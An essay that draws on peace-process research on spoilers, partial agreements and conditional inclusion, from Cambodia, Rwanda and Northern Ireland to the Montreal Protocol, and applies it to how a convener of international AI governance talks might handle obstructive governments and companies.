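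The deputy commander of the UN force wanted a show of strength, but Akashi chose the "departing train" strategy of holding the election on schedule without the Khmer Rouge while leaving it free to rejoin. He won support for this from China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's former patrons, and the UN moved its troops to protect the vote. The Khmer Rouge attacked UN staff before the May 1993 election but launched no military offensive against the vote, and by 1997 internal splits had nearly destroyed the group.

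Meanwhile, the State of Cambodia's police were attacking and killing members of the opposition. Akashi depended on the government's cooperation to hold the election, so he mostly overlooked the violations or raised them in private. After losing the vote, the government encouraged riots and some of its officials declared part of the country independent. The UN then accepted a power-sharing deal that gave the losers more power than their votes had earned. In July 1997 their leader, Hun Sen, attacked his coalition partners and drove their prince into exile. Stedman classes the State of Cambodia as a greedy spoiler and thinks Akashi failed to see how much it needed the UN for international legitimacy.

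In August 1993, the Rwandan government of President Juvénal Habyarimana signed peace accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel force made up mostly of Tutsi exiles. The Front vetoed any role in the new government for the CDR, a Hutu extremist movement, and the accords contained no plan for dealing with the CDR. In January 1994, the commander of the UN force, Roméo Dallaire, told his headquarters that a defector had described militias training to commit genocide. Habyarimana was also delaying the new government. The UN threatened to withdraw unless the parties carried out the accords.

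On 6 April 1994 Habyarimana agreed to implement the peace accords, and assassins killed him that night on his return to the capital. The Presidential Guard and the CDR immediately began killing moderate politicians and Tutsi. More than 800,000 people died in less than three months. The UN's threat to withdraw its peacekeepers had worked on Habyarimana, who preferred peace but feared his former followers. But it encouraged the extremists, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

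### How the mediators misread them

Stedman traces all three failures to a wrong diagnosis. In Rwanda, officials identified only one of two spoilers, and American officials assumed that Habyarimana could get the extremists to accept the peace agreement. In Angola, American officials expected Jonas Savimbi to settle, but his ambitions grew with each concession. In Cambodia, the UN focused so closely on the Khmer Rouge that it was unprepared when the government rejected the election result.

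The mediators had warnings in every case. Dallaire had sent his cable, a senior aide of Savimbi had defected and described plans for a surprise offensive, and UN human rights officials in Cambodia had protested about the government's conduct. Stedman blames organisational habits for the failure to act on these warnings. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and officials who knew him were unwilling to blame him. Mediators tend to assume that people sign agreements in good faith and that every dispute is negotiable, because negotiating is their job. Under pressure, they also reduce their aims to one visible achievement. In Cambodia that achievement was the election, and they ignored the government's conduct to protect the election.

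The host of an AI summit can make similar mistakes. A host that needs a visible success wants a text that every guest will sign, so it has a reason to treat every objection as a problem that new wording can fix. A government that has spent years promoting its own AI companies may also be slow to believe that one of them wants to block a rule altogether.

Misdiagnosis only partly explains what happened in Rwanda. The mistake was also convenient, because after its losses in Somalia the UN did not want the robust mission that an accurate diagnosis would have required. Stedman calls his findings provisional, and five cases he selected himself cannot prove a theory. He classes Savimbi as greedy but also says that Savimbi saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms, which is how he describes total spoilers. If the categories are this hard to apply with hindsight, mediators will often get them wrong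 during a crisis.

### Opportunity, and the mediator's own bias

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in 2007 that mediators should look at power before motives, according to *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, a student essay on E-International Relations that quotes them. In their view, "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler" that appears. Almost any party will demand more if it thinks it can improve its position by acting alone at a risk it is willing to take. A greedy spoiler is therefore any party with a good opportunity, and the mediator's task is to remove that opportunity.

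The five cases cannot settle this disagreement, because either motive or opportunity could explain the outcomes in the most telling comparison. Savimbi may have been more ambitious than Dhlakama, but he also had a disciplined army, a demoralised opponent and income from diamond mines. Dhlakama's RENAMO had only a few thousand troops in reserve and nothing valuable to sell. Stedman reports these differences and accepts that they helped inducement succeed in Mozambique. The Khmer Rouge fits his theory slightly better, because it gave up a legal place in politics while its foreign backers were deserting it, though it was still earning money from gems and timber.

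The political scientist Marie-Joëlle Zahar also explains spoiling by what parties stand to gain and lose, according to E-International Relations. Parties inside a peace process comply as long as they would lose more than they gained by returning to war. Parties outside it may refuse to join because disarming would endanger their survival or lose them territory. She notes that the Palestine Liberation Organization's attitude to peace with Israel fluctuated between 1993 and 2001, which is hard to explain if each party has a fixed type.

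In *Peace Building and Spoilers*, Newman and Richmond (2006) object to the label "spoiler". A party given that label may have rational objections to the terms, and its reasonable demands may look like sabotage to the other side. Some of these parties want to make the process fairer, not destroy it. Calling a party a spoiler therefore assumes that the settlement on offer deserves support, and the people who make that judgement are often the ones who designed the settlement. Newman and Richmond also argue that spoiling is encouraged when a settlement is imposed on an unwilling public, or when mediators offer concessions to keep their own efforts from failing.

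The Cambodian case partly supports them. The Khmer Rouge complained that the UN had not taken control of the State of Cambodia's administration as the accords required. Although the Khmer Rouge had total aims, Stedman concedes that the complaint had some merit. By paying it too little attention, the UN missed the other spoiler, the State of Cambodia. A convener needs to judge separately whether an objection is sound and why an actor raises it.

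Stedman's types therefore describe a party's behavior at a given time better than its permanent character. His questions about how many parties are resisting, and whether their leaders control them, don't depend on fixed types. The cases also support his warning that the same concession can end one dispute and prolong another, whether because of a party's ambitions or its opportunities.

The departing train strategy probably does less harm than the others when the convener has misjudged the actor's motives. It leaves a limited objector free to return, gives a greedy one no reward for waiting, and prevents a determined opponent from stopping everyone else. But it only works if the agreement is worth having without the missing party. In the ten-state example, an agreement was worth having with four members but not with three. The strategy also makes the convener dependent on the parties that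 remain, as Akashi was on the State of Cambodia.

### Questions for a convener of AI talks

Stedman studied only civil wars, so applying his questions to AI is an inference. An actor's behavior after the others have met its demand is likely to be the most informative evidence of why it defects or obstructs.

Suppose a draft agreement requires outside inspectors to test powerful AI models before release. One government objects that inspectors would see military secrets and proposes that only people with security clearance do the testing. The others agree and it signs, so its objection was to that one clause. Another government raises the same objection and gets the same change, but then asks for access to advanced chips, and after that for a later starting date, so it is bargaining for more. A government that rejects every version, including one that exempts military systems, and proposes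 only further study is probably opposed to any limit.

| What to look at | Objection to one clause | Bargaining for more | Rejection of any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-proposals | Other wording that serves the same purpose | Extra benefits, or exemptions for itself alone | None, or wording that leaves nothing to comply with |
| Response when the others meet its demand | Accepts the text | Makes a new demand | Gives a new reason for the same refusal |
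| Response to a firm deadline | Tries to settle beforehand | Waits until the last moment, then settles | Ignores it or urges others not to sign |
| Conduct outside the talks | Already follows much of the rule | Follows the rule where it is cheap or brings a reward | Expands the activity that the rule would restrict |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A new objection may be a fair response to a new draft. Delay is particularly weak evidence, since Fearon's work suggests that states bargain harder over deals they expect to last. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as opening models to inspectors or postponing a profitable release, are more reliable evidence than statements of support for testing, which any company can make.

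An actor might also reject every limit because it fears that its rivals would cheat. A convener can test this by offering inspections of the rivals if the actor accepts the same inspections. An actor with this fear has reason to accept, but if it wants only its rivals inspected, it is seeking an advantage. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the actor may fear that inspectors would steal its technology. The convener could then offer a less revealing inspection method before drawing any conclusion.

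Actors may also justify their violations by blaming each other, as the Khmer Rouge and the State of Cambodia did. Stedman warns that such an excuse may be true and still hide an intention to wreck the process. AI developers and governments can similarly argue that they cannot slow down while a competitor does not. The convener learns little by debating this with each rival separately. It could instead offer a commitment that takes effect only when both rivals accept it, which removes the excuse for refusing.

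A convener also needs to know whom each delegate can speak for. China sent a vice minister of science to Bletchley, and he may or may not have been able to speak for the armed forces or the security services. A company's policy staff may likewise promise something that its investors or research managers will not accept. Signs that a delegate lacks authority include backing down after consulting superiors, contradictory statements from different ministries, and promises that lapse when a chief executive leaves. If the resistance comes from others on the delegate's own side, pressing the delegate harder could weaken the one person who wants an agreement. The convener might do better to offer something the delegate can show at home, such as technical help or early access to test results.

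A single refusal is weak evidence of an actor's motives. China did not explain why it refused to join the Bletchley testing agreement. It may have objected to one clause, wanted better terms, or opposed any such arrangement. Britain would have learned more by privately offering China an amended text.

### Where the comparison with armed groups fails

Stedman's definition of a spoiler includes the use of violence, and nobody in AI talks is using it. A government that votes against a draft treaty is exercising a right that every state has, and a company that lobbies against a regulation is usually acting within the law. Calling them spoilers would suggest wrongdoing where there may be only disagreement. "Obstruction" is a safer word because it describes an act and leaves open whether the objection is sound.

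Conveners of AI talks also have less standing to judge demands. In Cambodia, the UN could measure the Khmer Rouge's demands against accords the group had signed. AI negotiators often have no such earlier agreement and are still arguing about which limits would be reasonable. The host country may also have AI companies that would gain if a rival accepted strict rules. Newman and Richmond's warning about biased mediators therefore applies more strongly to AI talks than to many peace processes. A convener could reduce the problem by asking people from other countries to assess contested objections.

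The ways of dealing with a determined opponent also differ. A peace mission can at least consider using force, which is not a sensible way to get a major power into an AI agreement. The UN marginalised the Khmer Rouge, but the other members of an AI forum could not do the same to a state that holds most of the world's computing power. They might have to wait for a change of government there, or start with subjects that don't depend on that state.

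Companies are easier to constrain than the Khmer Rouge, which the UN needed China and Thailand to help isolate. A government can pass a law that binds a company on its territory, even if the company rejects voluntary commitments. When a company rejects any limit, the convener's next step may therefore be to approach the company's government, which has to decide whether it wants the limit itself.

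## What peace processes show about including and excluding spoilers

Stedman based his advice on five spoilers in four civil wars. Other researchers have compared dozens of peace agreements, which became a more common way for conflicts to end. *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?* (Lanz, 2010) cites figures showing that the share of conflicts that ended after a peace settlement rose from 21 percent in 1946–1989 to 37 percent in 1990–2005. By comparing many agreements, researchers can test the common beliefs that an agreement fails if it leaves out an armed group and that admitting more parties makes an agreement harder to reach.

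### Deals that leave out some armed groups

Many scholars have advised mediators to include every armed group, because a group left outside may attack and drag the signatories back into war. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, doubted that such attacks would have this effect. The signatories know who is missing when they sign, so she expected them to have already taken further attacks into account. The outsiders would probably keep fighting, but the signatories would have no new reason to fight each other.

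She tested this on 82 peace agreements from 40 civil conflicts, following each conflict to the end of 2004. She counted peace as broken in any year when fighting between a government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people. In Colombia, for example, the government signed an agreement with a rebel group called the EPL in 1991, while two others, FARC and the ELN, kept fighting. Peace with the EPL lasted 13 years by this measure, but peace in the country as a whole failed immediately.

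The table gives her main results as relative risks. A figure of 2 means fighting was twice as likely to resume at any given time, and 1 means no difference. The ranges follow from the test statistics she reports.

| Comparison | Relative risk of renewed fighting | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between the government and a signatory: deals that left a group out, against deals that included every group | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
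| Fighting between the government and any group: deals that left a group out, against deals that included every group | 1.84 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Groups that had not signed, against groups that had | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Signatories when the government was fighting an outsider, against signatories when it was not | 1.05 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

Leaving a group out made renewed war in the country more likely, but Nilsson found no sign that it made the signatories more likely to fight. In the Philippines, the government's 1996 peace agreement with the MNLF held while two other groups kept fighting, although a faction of the MNLF broke away and fought too. In Burundi, three rebel groups that signed a peace agreement in 2000 stayed at peace while two others continued the war.

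The evidence that outsiders do no harm to the signatories' peace is limited, because signatories returned to fighting in only 29 cases. Nilsson's estimates are therefore imprecise, and are compatible with an outsider's attacks either more than doubling the risk that signatories fight or halving it. The finding of a higher risk for the country as a whole is firmer, though it loses statistical significance when she measures the number of parties differently.

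Her main analysis also leaves out groups that formed after the signing. *Peace for Our Time* identifies splinter factions that turn on former comrades, and new rebel movements, as further sources of violence after a settlement. When Nilsson added new groups as a check, her results for the country as a whole barely changed.

### More vetoes, longer wars

Adding parties can make a settlement harder to reach if each of them can block it. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) calls such parties veto players and uses monthly data to show that civil wars with more of them last longer. In a later book, Cunningham calculated that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two, and he compared Rwanda and Burundi to show why.

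With more veto players, fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone. Parties also learn less from fighting about who would win, so they adjust their demands more slowly. Each has an incentive to sign last, when the others most need its signature. They could bargain more easily by forming blocs, but their alliances shift from issue to issue.

Rwanda had two combatants, who entered talks early and signed an agreement that could have ended the war. In Burundi, talks lasted a decade before all the significant rebel groups had left the conflict. But Rwanda's quicker agreement excluded the extremists who then helped carry out the genocide. Negotiating with fewer parties produced an agreement sooner without making the excluded extremists any less dangerous.

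Cunningham's and Nilsson's results are compatible if a mediator doesn't let a group that refuses to sign block an agreement among the others. A government facing four rebel groups can sign with three without waiting for the fourth, but it will probably have to keep fighting the fourth.

### Violence during the talks

A party outside the talks can still try to destroy them. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, modeled how extremists do this using game theory and discussed the model in connection with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Extremist attacks work by making each side doubt the other side's moderates. They are most likely to wreck a peace process when the targeted public believes those moderates are strong enough to stop the attacks.

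As a hypothetical example, suppose voters think there is a 70 percent chance that the other side's leaders are sincere. If the leaders are strong, voters might expect a 10 percent chance of an attack if they are sincere and 60 percent if they are not. After an attack, the chance that the leaders are sincere drops to 28 percent (0.7 × 0.1 divided by 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6). If the leaders are weak, the chance of an attack might be 50 percent even if they are sincere, and still 60 percent if they are not. The same attack lowers the estimate only to about 66 percent, because voters did not expect weak leaders to prevent it.

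Researchers disagree about how often attacks wreck an agreement. Young's *Terrorism, Spoilers, and the Barriers to Resolving Civil Wars* describes a cross-country comparison in which he and Mike Findley found that terrorism can spoil a peace and renew a war. Reiter, who assembled a dataset of 300 peace agreements since the early 1990s, regards such violence as predictable and manageable. The Keough School's *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* supports parts of both views. Fighting was more likely to resume if violence had persisted during the negotiations or the negotiations had been short. But spoilers seldom derailed the process for good, and most countries where fighting resumed were at peace again within a year.

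Violence during talks may not cause the later failure. Both could happen because one party never wanted peace. The Keough School also traces many relapses into war to governments and rebels failing to carry out their promises, which a mediator can't prevent by choosing different participants.

### A seat without influence

*Can Inclusive Peace Processes Work?* (Paffenholz, 2015) reports a comparison of 40 peace and constitution-making negotiations between 1990 and 2013, in which mediators added other actors to the main warring parties. Parties reached and carried out agreements much more often when the added actors could influence an agreement's content or implementation. The number of added actors mattered less.

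Nepal's Constituent Assembly was the most representative body of its kind in Asia by gender, caste and minority, but the established parties made the decisions. Somalia's 2001 peace process gave women a quota in all six reconciliation committees, but required male clan elders to approve the committees' decisions. In Kenya in 2008, civil society groups had only consultative forums, yet they got most of their demands into the agreements. They wrote short joint papers, met the mediators and lobbied other governments.

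Paffenholz also found that broader inclusion did not make agreements less likely. When many additional actors had significant influence, the parties failed to agree in only one case. This finding does not necessarily contradict Cunningham's, because the two studied different participants. Paffenholz's additional actors were mostly civil society and women's groups, and only sometimes armed groups that mediators had left out. A women's group may improve an agreement but lack the power to restart a war if it dislikes the result.

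Her findings therefore offer little evidence about seating a party that might wreck the talks. The closest case is Guatemala, where the body representing civil society left out the landowners' association. The landowners then joined the political establishment in lobbying against implementing the peace agreement. They had no army but enough influence to weaken the agreement from outside.

### How mediators' choices distort the comparison

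All these comparisons face a selection problem because mediators don't choose participants at random. They may admit parties that were already willing to settle, and in Paffenholz's cases they often invited "like-minded" groups. If the parties they admit then keep the peace, being included may not have contributed to that outcome.

Selection alone could produce a difference as large as Nilsson's. In a hypothetical set of 100 armed groups, 60 want to settle and 40 don't. Groups that want to settle return to war 20 percent of the time, and the others 80 percent of the time, whether or not they sign. A mediator signs with 50 of the willing groups and 10 of the unwilling ones. Of the 60 signatories, 18 return to war, or 30 percent. Of the 40 outsiders, 26 do, or 65 percent. Outsiders are more than twice as likely to return to war, although signing changed nobody's behaviour.

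A simple comparison of signatories and outsiders can also understate what inclusion achieves. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, describes how terrorist attacks can persuade a government to negotiate. If governments talk to the most violent groups first, signatories start out more dangerous than outsiders. Outside pressure could have a similar effect. Some signatories to all-inclusive deals may have signed only because a third party pushed them, and Nilsson suggests this as one reason they might be more likely to fight.

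Mediators may also exclude a party for reasons that have little to do with its willingness to settle. Lanz separates the practical question of whether a party's presence would help produce a lasting settlement from whether it is consistent with the mediators' values. A mediator may need a party in the room but find it politically impossible to meet with people who have committed terrorist acts or been indicted by an international court.

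Of these studies, DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery (2023) deal with selection best, because they treat exclusion as something to explain. They examined civil war peace agreements from 1945 to 2013 and concluded that the groups a deal will leave out are predictable. They also found that political power-sharing and help from third parties were important in bringing those groups in later. Predicting exclusion doesn't remove its effect from the results, so their work mainly shows that the problem is real.

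Nilsson controls for how deadly a conflict was, how long it had lasted and whether peacekeepers were present, but she acknowledges that an unmeasured factor might explain both why parties sign and why they keep the peace. That weakens her estimate of about eight years of peace for a signatory and about two for a non-signatory. Her comparison between signatories of partial and all-inclusive deals is less vulnerable to this problem, because every group in it signed a deal. It still omits conflicts in which the parties expected a partial deal to fail and never signed one.

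### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's talks of 1996 to 1998 conditionally admitted parties with links to armed groups. In January 1996 a commission led by George Mitchell, a former American senator, proposed six principles that each party should accept before joining. The principles required parties to commit to exclusively peaceful means and to the total, independently verified disarmament of paramilitary groups. Parties also had to renounce force as a way of influencing the talks, promise to abide by any agreement reached, and take steps to end "punishment" killings and beatings.

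The IRA, which wanted a united Ireland, broke its ceasefire the next month with a bomb in London. The British and Irish governments therefore excluded Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, when the talks opened in June. The IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin accepted the Mitchell Principles in September. Days later the IRA said it had problems with parts of the principles and was not a participant in the talks. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the smaller UK Unionist Party, which wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, left the talks in protest at Sinn Féin's admission.

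Their departure did not end the talks, because decisions needed "sufficient consensus", not unanimity. A proposal could pass with the support of both governments, a majority of the parties, and parties that together represented a majority of unionist voters and a majority of nationalist voters. Each party's share of the vote in a May 1996 election determined how many voters it represented.

| Party | Community | Share of the 1996 vote | Position after September 1997 |
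|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster Unionist Party | Unionist | 24.2% | In the talks |
| Democratic Unionist Party | Unionist | 18.8% | Left in protest |
| UK Unionist Party | Unionist | 3.7% | Left in protest |
| Progressive Unionist Party | Unionist | 3.5% | In the talks |
| Ulster Democratic Party | Unionist | 2.2% | In the talks, out for four weeks in early 1998 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | Nationalist | 21.4% | In the talks |
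| Sinn Féin | Nationalist | 15.5% | In the talks, out for about a month in early 1998 |

The Social Democratic and Labour Party had most of the nationalist vote, so Sinn Féin could take part but couldn't block a decision alone. The Ulster Unionists had 24.2 percent of the vote, less than half of the unionist total of about 52 percent. They needed the support of at least one of the two other unionist parties still in the talks, the Progressive Unionists and the Ulster Democrats, both of which were linked to loyalist paramilitaries. Admitting these small parties allowed the talks to continue without the DUP.

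The governments enforced the principles against both sides. In January 1998 the Ulster Freedom Fighters, the paramilitaries linked to the Ulster Democratic Party, admitted killing Catholics, and the party left the talks just before the governments could expel it. In February the governments suspended Sinn Féin after the police blamed the IRA for two murders. They let both parties back within weeks. On 10 April the parties still in the talks reached the Good Friday Agreement, and 71 percent of voters in Northern Ireland approved it in a referendum. Paffenholz credits a large civil society campaign with helping to win the vote.

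The suspensions are good evidence that a forum can punish a breach without losing the member permanently. They were short, and both parties had reason to return. They are weaker evidence that the principles changed anyone's intentions. Republican leaders had been moving towards electoral politics for years, and Britain's new Labour government had stopped insisting that the IRA disarm before Sinn Féin could enter. The conditions may have selected parties that had mostly decided to settle, in which case they would not have restrained somebody like Savimbi in Angola.

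Keeping everyone in also led the parties to postpone the hardest question, paramilitary disarmament. In the agreement they promised only to use any influence they had to achieve it within two years. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005, and Britain suspended the new power-sharing government from 2002 to 2007, partly because unionists distrusted the IRA. The parties had weakened one clause to save the rest, which is a limited form of hollowing out. The DUP later became the largest unionist party and entered government with Sinn Féin in 2007, nearly ten years after leaving the talks.

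The agreement also survived an attack from outside. In August 1998 an IRA splinter group bombed Omagh and killed 29 people. Public support for the peace rose afterwards. Kydd and Walter's model may explain this, since Sinn Féin's leaders condemned the bombing and voters had little reason to think they had chosen to allow it.

### Afghanistan

The Taliban were not represented at the conference near Bonn that chose a new Afghan government in late 2001. The United States had attacked Afghanistan that October because the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, and the Taliban had lost Kabul and most of the north by the time the conference opened on 27 November. The United Nations invited four Afghan groups. The strongest, the Northern Alliance, had taken Kabul, and its members received more than half the posts in the interim cabinet, including defence, the interior and foreign affairs.

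As the conference ended on 5 December, Taliban leaders around Kandahar were discussing a surrender with Hamid Karzai, whom the delegates had just chosen to lead the country. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, publicly rejected any deal that would let the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live freely in Afghanistan. Taliban leaders regrouped in Pakistan and built an insurgency over the next few years. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN diplomat who ran the conference, later regretted the failure to bring the Taliban in.

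The case matches Nilsson's pattern. The factions at Bonn, which had fought one another through much of the 1990s, did not return to full-scale war among themselves, but the country did not get peace. The case also shows the danger of judging a party's importance at its weakest moment. The Taliban seemed finished in December 2001, but they could recruit and recover across a border that the new government didn't control.

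A seat at Bonn might not have prevented the Taliban insurgency. The Northern Alliance and the United States would probably have refused to attend with the Taliban, so inviting them might have meant no conference. The Taliban might also have taken cabinet posts and fought anyway. The offer around Kandahar suggests that an amnesty outside the main talks was at least worth testing. Mediators also had years afterward to correct the original exclusion by inviting the Taliban to later talks.

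The United States eventually negotiated directly with the Taliban, the spoiler in this case, and left out the Afghan government they were trying to overthrow. In the Doha agreement of February 2020, the United States promised to withdraw its troops within 14 months. The Taliban promised to keep al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to start talks with other Afghans. The agreement did little to restrain the Taliban, who did not have to accept a permanent ceasefire first. They continued to attack government forces and took Kabul in August 2021.

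### Talks with every armed group in Colombia

Colombia's 2016 agreement with FARC left out the ELN, and many former FARC fighters took up arms again when a president who disapproved of the deal carried it out badly. Gustavo Petro, who became president in 2022, offered talks to all the main armed groups under a policy he called "total peace". ACLED's *Total peace paradox in Colombia* (2024) found that violence fell while the armed groups grew stronger.

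In January 2025 the ELN allegedly killed several members of a FARC splinter group and threatened to kill a government negotiator, and the violence spread to civilians, according to Good Authority's *Colombia’s plan for peace seemed to work* (2025). Burns (2026) argues that ceasefires without verification or conditions in effect subsidized the groups they were supposed to disarm. The one disarmament process under Colombia's peace policy came out of regional talks, which had the structure that the national ceasefires lacked.

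Petro's policy differs from Northern Ireland's in more than the conditions. Colombia's groups earn money from crime and fight one another for territory, so a ceasefire with the state leaves them free to expand against their rivals. But ACLED's finding is still a reason not to measure success by how quiet things are during talks, since an actor can be quiet because it is getting stronger.

### What could carry over to AI agreements

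The most useful finding for a convener is that a partial agreement can survive when an outsider ignores it, at least if the members knew about the outsider when they signed. This applies best to agreements whose value doesn't depend on the outsider, such as sharing test results, and less well to limits on AI development. A Philippine rebel group that had made peace with the government did not fall behind when another group kept fighting. But a developer that stops while a competitor continues may lose its lead, customers and best researchers, and so may face growing pressure to leave the agreement.

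Cunningham's warning about vetoes should carry over to AI forums, because his reasons concern bargaining more than war. States and companies can also hold out to be the last to sign. But his estimate of the effect shouldn't be applied to AI forums, since nobody has shown that adding a fourth party with a veto does the same damage there as adding a fourth army does in a war. Northern Ireland suggests that a forum can seat a difficult party without letting it block decisions alone. However, a great power is likely to want more than Sinn Féin accepted, because Sinn Féin gained legitimacy from its seat and a great power doesn't need a forum's recognition.

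Kydd and Walter's argument about strong moderates may apply to governments and the companies they regulate. If a company secretly breaks a limit that its government has accepted, members who believe that the government controls its companies closely will probably conclude that it allowed the breach. They would be more forgiving of a government with weak enforcement, although the breach is just as dangerous. A convener could reduce the damage by asking each government at the start to state which companies and agencies it can and can't inspect.

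The reasons for settling also differ. Warring parties suffer losses every day they fight, which pushes them towards an agreement. AI developers earn money from the activity an agreement would restrict, and most of the harm may fall on others or come later. A convener therefore can't count on exhaustion to make a reluctant company or government negotiate.

AI agreements are also easier to breach secretly than peace agreements. Nilsson could use battle deaths to tell whether signatories had returned to war. Nobody can count hidden training runs that way, so an AI agreement among willing members might appear to hold for years while one of them was breaking it.

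## Setting the terms of entry and the cost of staying out

The governments that ran Northern Ireland's talks admitted Sinn Féin on conditions, gave it no power to block decisions alone, and suspended it when the police blamed the IRA for two murders. An AI forum can be equally specific about what it offers a difficult actor and what it asks in return. It also has to make the offer worth accepting, because in Barrett's model an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without contributing to it.

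### Between full membership and exclusion

A convener can set conditions for entry. European countries had to control inflation and budget deficits before they could adopt the euro, and Gilligan suggests that these tests may have been meant to keep out governments that would have wanted looser monetary policy. An AI forum could ask a company to open one of its models to outside testers before giving the company a seat. But members can abuse entry conditions by choosing ones they know a rival can't meet.

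An observer seat lets an actor attend without taking part in decisions. The World Trade Organization gives these seats to non-member governments, but normally expects them to start negotiating membership within five years. Observers can't block a text, but they can pass on what they hear, which was Bob Seely's worry about China at Bletchley. Observer seats therefore suit meetings whose papers will be public anyway.

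The forum can also split its work by subject, so that an actor can join one agreement and refuse another. Members of the Montreal Protocol ratify each major amendment separately. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, 116 the amendment agreed in London and 72 the one agreed in Copenhagen, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The members treat a country that hasn't ratified an amendment as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment covers and as a member for the rest. An AI forum that put incident reports and limits on development in separate agreements could keep a government in the first even if it refused the second. However, splitting the work makes it harder for negotiators to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

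Members can also accept different duties under one agreement. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal gives some states larger incentives than they need to comply, while tailoring the deals multiplies the work of negotiating them. That work should be manageable in AI, where only a few states and companies operate at the frontier.

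### Starting small or starting with everyone

Finally, a convener can admit actors in stages. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that an agreement tends to become deeper if it starts with a small, committed group than with many members.

Their reasoning uses the eleven states described earlier, numbered from strictest to loosest. A majority of the first five would choose state three's limit, and a majority of all eleven would choose state six's looser one. If the first five found the agreement, they can admit each of the others once it wants a limit close to theirs, perhaps because cleaner technology has become cheaper.

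The voting rule can also protect the founders' limit. Downs and colleagues assume that decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Suppose the founders have set state three's limit and admit the other states one at a time. With eight members, the five that want a looser limit are one vote short. With nine, ten or eleven members, those that want a looser limit have just enough votes, but only if state four joins them, so they can't loosen the limit further than state four will accept. If the states' preferences are evenly spaced, the final limit is still stricter than the one all eleven would have chosen together by majority.

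Some later theory supports this. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and grow large, and that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. But staged admission leaves outsiders free to do as they like while they wait. That matters more for AI than for many kinds of pollution, since a developer could build something dangerous before it was admitted.

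Gilligan disputes that the small start is necessary. In his example, three states share a body of water, and two are committed to cleaning it. The third wants to keep polluting but doesn't want the other two to pollute, so relaxing their limits would not make the agreement more attractive to it. All three do better if the committed states accept strict limits and the third accepts a loose one that is still below its current level of pollution.

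In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and an emissions limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the talks go to another round, possibly with a different proposer. Once everyone accepts, the members enforce the agreement by threatening to return to their old pollution levels for a time if anyone cheats. In his example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit without an agreement, and the fifth, which is more reluctant, would emit 2.

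| Emissions | No agreement | Agreement among the four | Agreement among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that makes the proposal | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes the agreement deeper. The state cuts its emissions by only a third, but this benefits the other states so much that three of them agree to larger cuts in return.

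The choice between the two arguments depends on whether every member must accept the same limit. Gilligan shows that if they must, in some cases no limit would be acceptable to all.

Some AI rules can vary between members. For example, governments could set different deadlines for testing new models, or require tests of different sizes of model. But an agreement never to publish the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen needs one rule for everybody, because a single exemption would defeat it. Staged admission is therefore more useful for rules that can't vary, although states still waiting to join could defeat those rules too.

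Two other assumptions in Gilligan's model matter for AI. In his example, the reluctant state would be better off outside the agreement and joins only because the model assumes that no agreement takes effect if an invited state refuses. Gilligan acknowledges this assumption as a limitation. His result shows that broad membership need not weaken the rules, but it doesn't show how to persuade a holdout to join.

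He also assumes that the level of pollution a state prefers for itself doesn't depend on what the others do. In a race to build advanced AI, the level of risk a participant accepts probably does depend on the others. For example, the four strict developers in the earlier risk calculation might cut corners if the lax one caught up.

Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups find deep cooperation harder in a first trade agreement because their members want different things. They don't expect group size to limit depth in follow-up agreements. If the same holds for AI, the number of members matters most when a forum writes its first binding text.

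### How the Montreal Protocol gained members

Treaties commonly restrict trade with non-members that don't meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) by SPREP, an environmental organisation of Pacific island governments. The Montreal Protocol combined such restrictions with funding and extra time for poorer countries. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, and had 163 members by 1997.

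The original Montreal Protocol required members to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, by 1998. Later decisions brought a complete phase-out in rich countries forward to the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten more years to comply.

Members stopped importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing its supply at once, while members could phase them out gradually. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

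An outsider could avoid the trade bans without signing if it submitted data on its compliance and the members agreed that it was complying fully. A similar clause would let the members of an AI agreement reward Taiwan for complying without deciding whether it can sign treaties.

The trade threat may have helped bring South Korea into the treaty, even though members never carried it out. South Korea's production of these chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have supplied itself. But its electronics industry exported goods worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs even if they contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. The next year, an expert panel concluded that such a ban wasn't worth the cost, because detecting tiny traces of the chemicals was too expensive or impossible.

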